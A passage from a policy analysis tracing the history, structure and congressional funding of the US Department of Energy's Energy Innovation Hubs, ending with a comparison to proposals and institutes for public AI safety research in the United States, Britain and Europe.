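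The bioenergy centres and the EFRCs also started without a specific authorization, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain the hubs' trouble. The size of the awards cannot by itself explain it either, because a bioenergy centre cost as much per year as a hub. The bioenergy centres had only three main sites, fewer than the eight hubs Chu wanted. They were a Republican president's project, yet a Democratic House committee praised them, so new energy centres did not need a president and Congress of the same party.

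The amount requested seems to have mattered more. The bioenergy centres needed about $75 million a year, the EFRCs up to $100 million, and ARPA-E got $15 million in its first regular budget. Chu asked for $280 million and received $66 million, which was close to what the bioenergy centres had needed and more than four times ARPA-E's $15 million. Congress may have been willing to put only something under $100 million a year into a new energy programme, however good the case for more.

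The hubs also suffered from coming last. In 2007 a reviewer could easily tell the bioenergy centres from ordinary research grants, but by May 2009 the same reviewer had to distinguish the hubs from three other programmes. ARPA-E had some of the same trouble. In June 2009 the Congressional Research Service advised Congress to ask how the agency would differ from the EFRCs and the hubs.

The way the hubs were managed added to their difficulties because, unlike the other three programmes, the hubs needed five offices to agree. In 2007 the House Appropriations Committee had said it was "disturbed" by how poorly the Office of Science and the applied offices coordinated their research, and had ordered the department to fix the problem. Two years later, Chu proposed a programme to the committee that depended on those offices working together.

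Four programmes are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The hubs were the most expensive request, the last to arrive, the least prepared and the most widely divided among offices, so any of these could have hurt them most. The economy also changed between the cases. Nobody can say how the EFRCs would have fared if the department had first proposed them in May 2009, after Congress had passed the stimulus. The comparison also leaves out most of the ideas that Congress never funded, which may have had the same strengths as the ones it did fund.

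This comparison is more useful for showing what a new programme can do without. A specific law was neither necessary nor, as ARPA-E's first 18 months show, sufficient. Stimulus money was not necessary either, since the bioenergy centres started before there was any.

Of these differences, Chu could most easily have changed the preparation, though preparing more would have taken time. After seven years of studies and workshops, the department took another 14 months to go from announcing the EFRCs to naming the winners. Chu had been Secretary for less than four months when he asked for eight hubs.

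## How did single-site hubs become consortia?

Most of the change happened before the first hub opened. Applicants had been forming teams of several institutions since 2009, and all three hubs the department chose in 2010 were run by such teams, although it had asked for a central location. The department kept asking for one until at least 2014. When it invited proposals for new solar-fuels hubs in 2020, its eligibility rules favoured teams from several institutions and no longer mentioned a central location.

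### The wording on location

The July 2009 plan called for a hub's investigators to be "centrally located (one building)". By 22 December, when Chu announced the competition for the first three hubs, the Department of Energy had returned to the less strict wording he used in May, with teams "ideally working under one roof". Its announcement also encouraged applicants to "form partnerships".

The Department of Energy invited proposals for the solar-fuels hub the same day. The public notice, *Energy Innovation* (2009), said the department might make the award to a consortium. The department's *Advance Class Waiver of Patent Rights for Technology Developed Under DOE Funding*, which settled who would own the hub's inventions, states that a hub "may be composed of diverse institutions".

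The January 2010 call for the nuclear hub was stricter. It required a lead organization with "a clearly defined central location (“one roof”)", according to the website of the winning team, the Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors (CASL).

The government required a consortium for the buildings hub from the start. In February 2010 several agencies issued a joint call for a group of co-applicants, each of which would receive a separate award from a different agency. The Department of Energy and its partners wanted the group to work within "a defined geographic region", which could cross city and county boundaries. Closeness still mattered, but it now meant being in the same metropolitan area. The agencies' aims included creating jobs and raising the region's economic output. Brookings' *Energy hubs regionalism a new vision for innovation and jobs* approvingly described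 the plan as an attempt to create "a true regional innovation center". The think tank had proposed regional energy institutes a year earlier.

On 1 August 2010 the U.S. Department of Energy published a general description of the hubs. It required that the lead institution "must provide a central location", but only "ideally" would each hub have one "housing many of the investigators". A partner could therefore join a hub without sending anyone to its central location. The department had just chosen the winning teams for the nuclear and solar-fuels hubs, so this wording may partly describe them.

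The next call, for a battery hub, explicitly allowed for collaborators working far apart. The Department of Energy's *Energy Innovation Hub* (2012) asked for a lead institution with a "central location for the Hub" and a commitment, "when needed", to "frequent virtual meetings to enable meaningful long distance collaboration".

Two years later the department invited the existing solar-fuels hub to apply for renewal. Under the Department of Energy's *Energy Innovation Hub Renewal* (2014), the lead still needed "a clearly defined central location", and it had to do more of the work than any other member. In a team of ten, a lead could meet the second condition by doing little more than a tenth of the work.

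A 2018 law required hubs to be consortia. In *Research to Enable Fuels from Sunlight* (2020), the Department of Energy wrote that it would "prioritize funding of multi-institution efforts". T&D World's *DOE to Provide US$100 Million for Solar Fuels Research* (2020) reported that officials expected one lead institution to apply on behalf of several. In its announcement, the Department of Energy (2020) defined hubs as "integrated multidisciplinary, multi-institutional research teams", without mentioning location.

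The call that led to the 2024 battery awards was similar. The Department of Energy's *Energy Innovation Hub Program* (2023) describes what officials wanted from a hub's director, team and research, and that description does not include a request for a central location. Officials expected to make up to three awards for the same topic, whereas Chu had wanted one hub for each problem.

### What the department awarded

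The table lists the hubs for Chu's original topics, along with the critical materials hub that Congress funded in 2012. The department seldom counted a hub's sites, but most partners worked mainly at their own sites, so the number of sites was probably close to the number of institutions. The last column gives each hub's main base or the spread of its members.

| Hub | Awarded | Lead institution | Partners | Location |
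|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor simulation (CASL) | 2010 | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 9 founding partners and about 12 other contributors | Oak Ridge, with satellite offices at partners |
| Fuels from Sunlight (Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis) | 2010 | California Institute of Technology | 7 | Two main sites, Pasadena and Berkeley |
| Energy-efficient buildings (Greater Philadelphia Innovation Cluster) | 2010 | Pennsylvania State University | Universities, laboratories, companies and regional agencies | Philadelphia Navy Yard |
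| Batteries (Joint Center for Energy Storage Research) | 2012 | Argonne National Laboratory | 13 | Argonne, near Chicago |
| Critical materials (Critical Materials Institute) | 2013 | Ames Laboratory | 17 | Ames, Iowa |
| Batteries, renewed | 2018 | Argonne National Laboratory | 16 or 17 | Argonne, near Chicago |
| Solar fuels (Liquid Sunlight Alliance) | 2020 | California Institute of Technology | 6 | Members in three states |
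| Solar fuels (Center for Hybrid Approaches in Solar Energy to Liquid Fuels) | 2020 | University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill | 5 | Members in five states |
| Batteries (Energy Storage Research Alliance) | 2024 | Argonne National Laboratory | About 14 | Members' own sites |
| Batteries (Aqueous Battery Consortium) | 2024 | Stanford University | About 14 | Members' own sites |

The number of universities in the renewed battery hub is uncertain because the Department of Energy's *DOE Energy Innovation Hubs* says there are eleven but names only ten.

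The first solar-fuels hub came close to what Chu had wanted. All its members were in California, according to the department's award announcement, reprinted in Advanced Biofuels USA's *California Team to Receive up to $122 Million for Energy Innovation Hub* (2010). But most of its work took place at Caltech and at Chu's old laboratory in Berkeley, which are several hundred miles apart, so even this hub was not in one building.

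The buildings hub also had a real base, at a former naval shipyard, but the department paid for only part of a wider project. Veilleux, Gibbons and Rickerson put the whole award at $129.7 million in *New England and the Regional Energy Innovation Cluster*. That matches the call, which listed $122 million for the hub and $7.7 million from the other agencies for things such as public works and advice to small businesses.

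In 2010 the solar-fuels programme was one hub in one state, with a budget of about $25 million a year. The two hubs that replaced it in 2020 had members in eight states and were to share up to $20 million a year. Caltech and Berkeley Lab, which had been at the centre of the original hub, remained partners in one of the new ones.

### A virtual roof at Oak Ridge

The department announced on 28 May 2010 that a team led by Oak Ridge had won the nuclear hub (Department of Energy, *Deputy Secretary Poneman Announces Team led by Oak Ridge National Lab Selected*, 2010). The hub, CASL, was to write software that simulates the inside of a light water reactor, so that engineers could study problems such as the deposits that build up on fuel rods and corrode them. American nuclear power stations use this type of reactor, which is cooled by ordinary water.

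CASL had ten founding partners. The Oak Ridge, Idaho, Los Alamos and Sandia national laboratories supplied physicists, computer scientists and supercomputers. MIT, the University of Michigan and North Carolina State University taught and researched nuclear engineering. Westinghouse designed reactors and fuel, the Tennessee Valley Authority operated six reactors, and the Electric Power Research Institute did research for the electricity industry. About a dozen other organizations in the United States and Europe contributed, according to Route Fifty's *Scientists creating advanced computer simulation of nuclear reactor* (2010).

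The ten founders had "self-selected one another", according to the Department of Energy's *Technology Transition Case Study*, prepared for the department's 2015 review of energy technologies. They began work on their plan and proposal in August 2009, within weeks of the July paper, two months before Congress approved any money for hubs and five months before the call that asked for "one roof". By the time of that call, the team already had members from Massachusetts to California.

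CASL called its solution a "virtual one roof". The director, deputy director and chief scientist worked mostly at Oak Ridge, where the hub had its main office. Other researchers could take part without moving there permanently. CASL's *One-Roof Culture* describes how the hub set up satellite offices at its partners' sites, each with desks and meeting space for a local team drawn from several disciplines. CASL put a senior manager in charge of a separate project, the Virtual Office, Community, and Computing laboratory, which developed the video and networking systems that connected the sites.

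The whole team met for one week each month. During that week, detailed reviews, planning and work towards particular deadlines replaced the usual weekly updates. The meetings alternated between in-person and virtual, so someone based in Michigan or Idaho would have been with the rest of the team in person for about six weeks a year.

CASL also defined co-location in a way that fitted this arrangement, as "a significant collection of CASL partners in one physical location" working on the hub's goals. The location would often be Oak Ridge but could be anywhere, so a week of joint work at a conference centre would count. Half of the monthly weeks were virtual and did not meet even this loose standard, but CASL counted them, saying that it would meet its commitment to co-location through "a combination of physical and virtual collocation".

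Management was much more centralized than the research. The director had authority over the entire programme and made the final decisions about money after consulting the other senior leaders. Oak Ridge paid the partners through subcontracts that it usually set up or renewed each year. Staff worked from a common plan, updated every six months, with more than 100 milestones a year. The partners held no formal votes, but executives from all ten sat on a board that advised the director and reviewed changes of more than $2 million in a partner's budget.

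This preserved part of what Chu had admired at Bell Labs. A technically expert director could move money from a weak project to a better one without asking the department to run a new competition. But six planned weeks a year left little room for chance conversations like the one with Arthur Ashkin that started Chu trapping atoms.

The loss probably mattered less for CASL than it would have for a chemistry laboratory. CASL's main product was software, which people in different cities can write and test together, and its researchers did not all need to share one set of instruments. Solar-fuels researchers, who have to make materials and test them in devices, would have had more to gain from working in the same laboratory.

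### Why the partners stayed where they were

The best-documented cause is that the department let applicants assemble their own teams. The Department of Energy's *Energy Innovation Hub for Modeling and Simulation* (2011) describes "an open competition for a team to operate" the nuclear hub. The department also helped applicants find partners. At a workshop in Washington in December 2009, they could present their strengths for "teaming opportunities", according to the notice in SAM Daily (2009). Applicants had good reason to recruit the best groups in the country, wherever they were, since a laboratory applying alone would have had to look stronger than four applying together. This motive is an inference, because without a record of the losing proposals, nobody can tell whether single-site teams applied and lost or never applied.

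CASL also needed software and data that were already spread across different organisations. According to CASL, the department's call showed that it wanted the hub to build on simulation software from its other programmes and from other agencies, and to check its results against data from working reactors. The Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors could not be moved to Oak Ridge, and even its engineers may have been more useful at home. CASL relied on experts from its industrial partners to guide the programmers and to persuade their own managers to release test data. Engineers who had moved to Oak Ridge for five years might have found it harder to persuade those managers.

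The length of the awards probably mattered too, although the evidence is indirect. CASL made a point of not requiring people to move, but it did not say why. A hub's funding was for five years, but Congress could cut it in any year, and CASL's partners usually had subcontracts for a year at a time. Few senior scientists would give up a permanent post or move a family on those terms. In 2014 the department refused to open the solar-fuels hub to competition, partly because of the "long lead time in establishing a fully operational Hub". A new hub that took a year or two to bring people together would have only three or four years left in its first term.

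The department banned new buildings from July 2009 to the 2023 battery call, so the ban cannot explain why the wording on location changed during those years. It may help explain why applicants never followed the original wording. A hub could spend up to $10 million of its $22 million first-year award on premises and equipment, which left as little as $12 million for research. The 2012 battery hub had even less in its first year, $20 million for everything.

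Still, a hub could lease a building for its first five years. The Berkeley bioenergy institute had planned to do this for its six Bay Area partners on a similar budget. The ban on construction therefore need not have prevented a single-site hub, but it made one practical mainly for teams that already lived close together. By 2020 the department seems to have stopped planning for a move. Chu had wanted the first year to be the most expensive, but the department warned applicants for the new solar-fuels hubs that their first year's funding might be lower than in later years, because projects take time to reach full speed.

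Cost sharing gave companies a reason to join without moving their staff. CASL's industrial partners had to cover at least 50% of costs, presumably those of their own participation, and could do so by lending experts at reduced rates or supplying software and data. A company that lends an engineer part-time will usually want the engineer to stay on its own site. But this explains only the industrial members, and seven of CASL's ten founders were laboratories or universities. The 2023 battery call required no cost sharing for basic research, and the winners were still consortia.

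The political explanation has the least evidence, except for the buildings hub. The agencies behind that hub openly wanted regional growth, and the Department of Labor praised clusters as a way to create jobs "in different parts of the country". No comparable statement survives for the nuclear or solar-fuels hubs. CASL's ten founders had their headquarters or main sites in eight states, including Tennessee and Idaho, the home states of Zach Wamp and Mike Simpson. Both men had taken part in the House debates about the Department of Energy's budget. That spread would have helped CASL win support in Congress. But two months after choosing CASL, the Department of Energy gave the solar-fuels hub to a team entirely from California, which it probably would not have done if it were mainly trying to please more states.

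Later funding calls provide slightly more evidence that the department deliberately spread money around. In 2023 it encouraged battery teams to include universities that mostly serve minority students and other institutions that seldom received money from the Office of Science. But this preference concerned institutions rather than states, and it came long after the hubs had become consortia.

These causes applied at different times. Self-assembled teams and scattered expertise largely explain why the first nuclear hub was a consortium, while the buildings hub was one because the government asked for it. After 2018, the law required every new hub to be a consortium. For the first solar-fuels hub and the first battery hub, the documents show what the department allowed but not why the members chose to work as they did.

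### Dilution or adaptation?

The department's own reasoning supports the view that it diluted Chu's idea. In the August 2010 description, officials wrote that the leaders of the wartime laboratories and Bell Labs understood "the necessity of close-quarters give-and-take" between basic researchers and technology developers. If such close contact was necessary, CASL's six weeks a year were a poor substitute. CASL also defined co-location so loosely that the rule was almost impossible to break, since any sizeable project brings its members together sometimes.

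The later hubs also lost part of their purpose, which was to develop an idea until industry could take over. In 2020 the department limited the solar-fuels hubs to "fundamental scientific research" and named published papers as a measure of success. In 2023 it warned that it might reject, without review, battery proposals related to current commercial activity. Such hubs look much like large Energy Frontier Research Centers, and the same part of the Office of Science manages both. By 2020, the House committee's 2009 complaint that the two programmes overlapped would have been harder to answer.

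A defender of the change could argue that Chu's models never depended on a single building. According to the same August 2010 page, the department wanted to copy the Manhattan Project's "forceful centralized scientific management". The page's two examples, Los Alamos in New Mexico and the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, were about a thousand miles apart. Bell Labs also had many sites. On this view, CASL kept the important feature, a director in charge of one plan and one budget, and gave up only the single location.

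This is a good argument, but it overlooks the size of the older laboratories. Although Los Alamos was one site among several, a large number of scientists from different fields lived and worked together there every day, as they did at Murray Hill. A CASL satellite office had only a few local researchers.

The department's renewal decisions slightly support the defenders' case. In January 2015 it renewed CASL for up to $121.5 million over five years, almost exactly what it had first offered, according to ENEWSPF's *Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors* (2015). It had just offered the far more geographically concentrated solar-fuels hub no more than $75 million, nearly 40% less than its original award. The department evidently did not regard distance as a serious fault in CASL. However, the difference in funding may have had nothing to do with location, because different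 offices managed the two hubs, and CASL had customers who already owned reactors, while no solar-fuels industry existed to use the other hub's inventions.

CASL's structure also let it change its expertise more easily than a laboratory that has hired permanent staff and fitted out a building. CASL expected its partners' roles to change as the research developed, and it was prepared to add a founding-level partner or let one leave.

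No hub did the same research both at a single site and across several, so the evidence cannot show how much the scattered teams lost by being apart. CASL seems to have adapted the single-site model rather than diluted it. It needed reactor data and existing software from several institutions, and it paid for regular meetings and strong central management to coordinate the work. The case for dilution is stronger for the hubs from 2020 onward, because the department stopped asking for a central location and dropped most of the engineering work that working close together was supposed to help.

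## Did Congress come to accept the hubs?

Congress came to accept the hubs, but only as a small programme. It added two hubs to the first three, and in 2018, when Republicans controlled both chambers, it gave them a permanent basis in law. But it never funded anything close to Chu's original plan. In fiscal year 2026 the Office of Science's hubs for batteries and solar fuels together received $46.7 million, less than the $66 million the first three hubs started with in 2010.

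### Two more hubs

The administration asked for a battery hub in its 2011 budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee was willing to provide $22 million, and Pastor's subcommittee in the House had said it supported the request. But Congress never finished a regular energy and water bill for that year. It funded all of 2011 through continuing resolutions, which usually ban new projects, and that is probably why the hub had to wait.

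Congress funded it in the 2012 budget, together with a hub for critical materials, such as the rare earth metals in wind turbine magnets. According to the Department of Energy, the materials hub would try to increase the American supply of these materials and reduce the amounts manufacturers needed. The administration had also asked for a hub on the electric grid that year, but Congress did not fund it.

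Critical materials had not been on Chu's 2009 list. Only four of his eight topics became hubs: nuclear reactor simulation, fuels from sunlight, buildings and batteries. The other four were solar electricity, the grid, carbon capture and extreme materials.

These are the same four that the Senate committee had refused in July 2009, mostly without giving a reason. The administration tried again for the grid hub and failed. It may have given up on some of the others, so the list does not prove that Congress remained opposed to all of them. But it does show how much a new programme can depend on its first budget, because a topic that missed the first round had to compete with existing hubs and with newer ideas such as critical materials.

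### Two bills that failed

The hubs started without a law of their own, and the House twice tried to give them one. The first attempt was a provision in the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which never became law. The House passed that bill only a few weeks before it cut Chu's eight hubs to one in its spending bill.

The second attempt came a year later in a broad science bill, the U.S. Congress's *America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010* (2010). The version the House passed would have given the hubs up to $110 million in 2011, rising to $210 million a year in 2014 and 2015, for a total of $860 million over five years.

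Those amounts fit Chu's original plan closely. At his figures of $35 million for a hub's first year and $25 million for each later year, $110 million would have paid for the three existing hubs and one new one. The next three amounts would have paid for one more hub in 2012, two in 2013 and one in 2014, bringing the total to eight. The House was apparently prepared to authorize the whole programme less than a year after it had voted to fund a single hub. Authorizing hubs was much easier than funding them because members did not have to find the money.

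The bill also dealt with some of the appropriators' complaints about planning. Each hub would have had an outside advisory committee, and a board within the department would have overseen all the hubs. The Secretary could have taken money back from a hub that broke conflict-of-interest rules. Each hub would have belonged to the office that normally handled its subject. This would have settled who was in charge of each hub, but not how the offices would work together.

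The hubs section did not become law, and for another eight years the hubs relied only on yearly appropriations and the department's general powers. The lack of a specific authorization had little visible effect. In that time the department opened two more hubs, renewed two of the original three and closed the third.

### The 2015 hearing

In June 2015 the energy subcommittee of the House science committee heard from the directors of the four hubs then operating, which worked on solar fuels, nuclear simulation, batteries and critical materials. The buildings hub had already closed because of concerns about its goals, cost and performance. AIP's *House Hearing Finds Support for DOE Energy Innovation Hubs* (2015) describes a low-key session of less than ninety minutes in which both parties supported the hubs.

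Randy Weber, the Texas Republican who chaired the subcommittee, said that with suitable goals and oversight "this kind of collaborative research and development is just common sense". Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the full committee, wrote in favour of cooperation between national laboratories and universities on basic scientific problems. Alan Grayson of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, hoped Congress would give the hubs the resources they needed.

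In AIP's account, only Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, expressed clear doubts. He criticized CASL, the nuclear hub, for working on what he considered an old technology. Weber saw this work as an advantage. CASL's software could help engineers estimate how ageing affects a reactor's parts, and he thought it would be important in deciding whether to extend the licences of the country's 99 nuclear plants.

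Weber's interest suggests results had helped. In 2009 Chu could only tell Congress what a hub might do, whereas by 2015 CASL had a product with obvious users. But the hearing was a poor test of the hubs' results, because all four witnesses ran hubs. One of them said a hub could do in two years what would normally take twenty, and nothing in the account suggests anyone asked for proof.

The closure of the buildings hub, which had performed badly, may also have helped, because it showed that the department could hold the other hubs to some standard.

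The programme was also much cheaper than the eight hubs Chu had proposed. Four hubs at $25 million each would cost $100 million a year, half as much as eight, and the solar-fuels hub had just accepted a smaller budget. Members could praise the model in 2015 without committing to the original plan's cost of more than $2 billion over a decade.

There is less evidence that members liked the hubs because partners in their districts benefited. The hubs had dozens of partners by 2015, but none of CASL's ten founding partners had its main base in Texas. Some of its smaller contributors may have been there. The member who complained, Rohrabacher, came from California, where the whole solar-fuels hub was located. A single hearing without a vote cannot rule out this explanation, and partners may have mattered more to members who did not attend.

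New members do not explain much of the change in Congress either. Frelinghuysen had questioned the administration's priorities in 2009. After Republicans won the House in 2010, he became chairman of the energy and water subcommittee, and he held that post when Congress added the battery and critical materials hubs.

The friendly hearing of 2015 also can't be compared directly with the cuts of 2009, because different committees were involved. The appropriators, who made the cuts, have to choose between funding a hub and funding a lock on the Tennessee River, while the science committee, which held the hearing, writes authorizations and doesn't face that choice. The money the appropriators provided is a better measure of how their attitude changed, and they had been funding four or five hubs a year since 2012.

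The simplest explanation is that the hubs were no longer new. In 2009 the appropriators had protected programmes that already had staff and supporters, and by 2015 the hubs had both. Their modest cost and CASL's usefulness made them easier to defend, but Congress had been generous to older programmes that had less to justify them.

### The law of September 2018

Congress finally authorized the hubs in section 206 of a law dated 28 September 2018. That section, now section 18632 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, repeats much of the 2010 House bill, sometimes almost word for word.

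Under section 206, the Secretary must run a hub programme and make awards to consortia. A consortium needs at least two members, which can be universities, government bodies including national laboratories, nonprofits with relevant expertise, or any other entities the Secretary considers appropriate. They must sign a binding agreement that covers how they will manage the hub, how they will keep costs down and what budget they propose. The consortium must operate as a nonprofit.

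Under the law, a hub should do its work at one central location "if practicable". If its members will be in different places, their application must include a communications plan to keep the work closely coordinated. A national laboratory and a nearby university could still form a single-site hub of the kind Chu wanted. But one institution can no longer apply alone, so the law excludes a hub organized exactly like Bell Labs, with one employer and one management.

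Several clauses respond to objections that the House appropriators had raised in 2009. The table sets them side by side.

| Objection in 2009 | What the 2018 law requires | How far this answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs overlapped with EFRCs, ARPA-E and the Bioenergy Research Centers | The Secretary must coordinate hubs with the department's other research and with industry, and avoid unnecessary duplication | Partly, since nothing defines "unnecessary" |
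| Officials disagreed about whether a hub needed a physical location | One location if practicable, otherwise a communications plan | Fully, by allowing both |
| Officials gave inconsistent accounts of how they would choose sites | An open competition, in which the Secretary considers each consortium's agreement and existing facilities | Mostly |
| Officials could not explain how they would measure progress | Yearly reports on spending and projects, and a merit review before any renewal | Partly, since the reviewers must still decide what counts as progress |
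| Eight hubs might cost more than $2 billion over ten years | Terms of no more than five years and no new buildings | Partly, since nothing limits the number of hubs or renewals |
| It was unclear how the department would choose future topics | The Secretary chooses a focus for each hub | Hardly at all |

Most of these rules were already in the department's July 2009 paper. The law keeps the ban on new buildings but lets a hub renovate existing space or build a test bed if the Secretary agrees that the research needs it. Congress was largely approving what the department already did, including allowing hubs to have several sites.

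Renewal is the main exception. In 2009 the department said a third term would be possible only in extremely rare cases, and in 2015 hubs were still supposed to end after their second term. At the hearing that year, Grayson asked whether a hub doing promising research should be able to continue if it passed a merit review. The 2018 law allows this, with no limit on the number of terms. A hub seeking renewal needs only a "rigorous merit review", whereas under the 2010 House bill it would have had to win another competition.

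Like the department's own loosening of its renewal rules in 2009, this should help with recruitment but makes a weak hub harder to close. An existing hub will usually look good in a review that does not compare it with rival teams, because it already has equipment, data and people who are used to working together.

Overall, the 2018 law gave the Secretary more freedom than the House had proposed in its 2010 bill. It left out some of the bill's controls, including the oversight board and the outside advisory committees, and removed a requirement that hubs work in areas that private companies were not serving. It also expanded the list of permitted subjects to include critical materials, basic research and any other energy technology the Secretary might choose.

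The law requires the Secretary to give each hub a "unique" focus, which seems to conflict with the department's later decisions to make two awards for solar fuels in 2020 and two for batteries in 2024. The department may consider the technical approaches different enough, since one battery team, for example, works specifically on batteries with water-based electrolytes.

Unlike the 2010 bill, section 206 does not authorize a specific amount of money. It requires the Secretary to run a programme, but Congress decides the programme's size each year. The bioenergy centres had already shown that a mandate can have little effect without money. Congress does not seem to have revised the hubs' law since. The U.S. Code's *Energy Innovation Hubs* lists only the 2018 law as its source.

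### The hubs in late 2026

The Office of Science now supports hub research on two of Chu's original topics, batteries and solar fuels. The budget for batteries is $25.9 million a year, and the two solar-fuels hubs share $20.8 million. The department renewed both solar-fuels awards in 2025 after outside scientists reviewed them.

The Department of Energy's budget request for 2027 refers to a single battery award, although the department chose two teams in 2024. This is probably loose wording, since the amount has not changed since 2025. The department counts 2026 as the fourth year of funding for the battery work, so it will soon have to decide what happens after the fifth.

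The nuclear hub's second and last term ended in 2020. The critical materials hub began in the department's efficiency office, which is now part of a new Office of Critical Minerals and Energy Innovation. The administration asked to cut that office's 2027 budget by 40%, to $1.12 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1.85 billion, almost the same as in 2026. Critical minerals are a priority for both, as the office's name suggests, so the subject seems fairly safe even if the office shrinks.

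The administration treated the Office of Science's hubs unusually well in the same request. The table compares them, in millions of dollars, with other parts of Basic Energy Sciences, the programme that funds them.

| Budget line | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery hub | 25.9 | 25.9 | None |
| Solar-fuels hubs | 20.8 | 20.8 | None |
| EFRCs | 130.0 | 118.6 | −9% |
| Materials discovery, design and synthesis | 78.6 | 35.1 | −55% |
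| Photochemistry and biochemistry | 86.0 | 30.8 | −64% |
| Whole programme | 2,528.5 | 2,146.1 | −15% |

The photochemistry line also pays for research on solar fuels, so the administration's request would cut that research by almost two-thirds while leaving the hubs alone. In 2007 House appropriators had worried that a few large centres might absorb the money for biofuel research, and this request would have a similar effect on solar fuels. The reason may be that the department would have to break commitments made in earlier years to cut the hubs, whereas it can shrink the other lines by making fewer new grants.

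The solar-fuels hubs' survival is still surprising, because the administration requested nothing for wind, solar and hydrogen research in the applied offices. The Department of Energy described the hubs carefully. Its summary of their 2026 funding mentions "solar fuels generation", but the 2027 entry has only "fuels generation". It also emphasizes that the hubs could reduce the need for rare earths and other critical materials, and that they use artificial intelligence to find new ones. The hubs have probably survived partly because researchers can present the same chemistry as climate policy to one administration and as mineral security to the next.

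The hubs also have organized support from the Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbied Congress in 2026 to "maintain and grow" them, the EFRCs and the Bioenergy Research Centers, along with newer centres for quantum information and microelectronics. The House committee complained about overlap in 2009, but Congress has since allowed the department to create more such programmes, though not all have lasted. The Energy Earthshot Research Centers received $7 million from Basic Energy Sciences in 2025 and nothing in 2026.

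Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget. The House Appropriations Committee approved its energy and water bill in the spring by 34 votes to 25, according to the American Public Power Association. The committee rejected most of the cuts to science. A June summary by the American Geophysical Union (2026) shows $2.78 billion for Basic Energy Sciences, about $630 million more than the President requested. The Senate committee released its own draft in November, "ending a long delay" (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).

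The two chambers have not yet agreed, so the department is operating under a continuing resolution until 11 December. The House cleared it on 1 September, a month before the fiscal year began (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Negotiations were still under way in November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. This delay should harm the hubs much less than the 2011 delay did, because none of them is waiting to start.

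## What does the case suggest for a public AI safety centre?

The hubs' history suggests that the easiest way to start a government laboratory for AI safety would be to enlarge an existing body, and that Congress would probably begin with a modest sum. The United States and Britain both have public institutes that test advanced AI systems, and neither needed its own law to open. But the comparison with the hubs is limited, mainly because a few companies own the systems such a laboratory would study and employ many of the people who understand them.

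### Testing bodies, laboratories and networks

Proposals for a public AI safety centre usually describe one of three kinds of organisation. A testing body checks companies' AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. A research laboratory employs its own scientists, usually at one main site, to find ways of making AI systems reliable and keeping them under control. A network pays for the same kind of research at many universities and institutes, with researchers staying where they already work.

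The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a mid-2025 plan from the Federation of American Scientists, would turn it into a much larger "CAISI+". The enlarged centre would test models, research ways to control AI, and warn the President directly of emergencies.

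The same policy group, the Federation of American Scientists, also published a plan for a separate laboratory, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The Commerce Department would sponsor the laboratory and an outside organization would run it, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The government would set the goals, and the scientists would have some freedom in how they pursued them. Besides working on safety, they would advise the department on export controls and international standards.

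The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is by far the most expensive proposal. The new institution's scientists would pursue several lines of research at once to try to make AI trustworthy. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a plan for an institution in *Building CERN for AI*. The idea has some political support: the Centre for Future Generations points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI.

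| | CAISI+ | National AI Laboratory | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Testing, emergency warnings and research | Research, testing and technical advice | Research on trustworthy AI |
| Who would run it | Commerce Department | A contractor, for the Commerce Department | A new European institution |
| Cost | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year | A few tens of millions of dollars a year for a prototype, perhaps $130 million for the full version | €30–35 billion over three years |
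| Location | A secure facility, with extra computing at national laboratories | Left open | One centre for researchers, and one to five for computers |

The $130 million is the budget of the Software Engineering Institute, which the Federation of American Scientists used as a comparison. The institute is a research centre for the Defense Department with about 700 staff. The prototype would cost about as much as one energy hub. The European laboratory would cost roughly 30 times what all eight of Chu's hubs would have cost in their first five years.

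Other proposals would not require a new laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists has also urged the federal government to stimulate research on AI reliability and security. A House bill from December 2025 would have the National Academy of Sciences design a grant programme for safe AI research, according to congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025).

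A safety centre is also different from a government project to build powerful AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that the United States, its allies and companies train the most advanced models together. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considered how to reduce the risks if the US government took over the development of human-level AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* falls between a safety centre and a project of this kind. Under that plan, the government would compel companies to collaborate on safety research and to train risky models in secure facilities. Chu never sought that kind of power over energy companies, so the hubs are a poor guide to such projects.

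### How the British and American institutes began

In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a new taskforce on advanced AI. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) credits the summit with leading to institutes in the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada.

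Ministers put the British institute inside the science department, so they did not need a new law to create it. Parliament approves its money as part of the department's budget. Because a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, a minister with the Treasury's support seldom has to worry that legislators will remove the funding for one new laboratory. Chu did not have that protection, even though his own party led Congress.

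The institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, now has roughly £50 million a year. It still tests models, and it also runs a fund for research elsewhere. By February 2026 the fund had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

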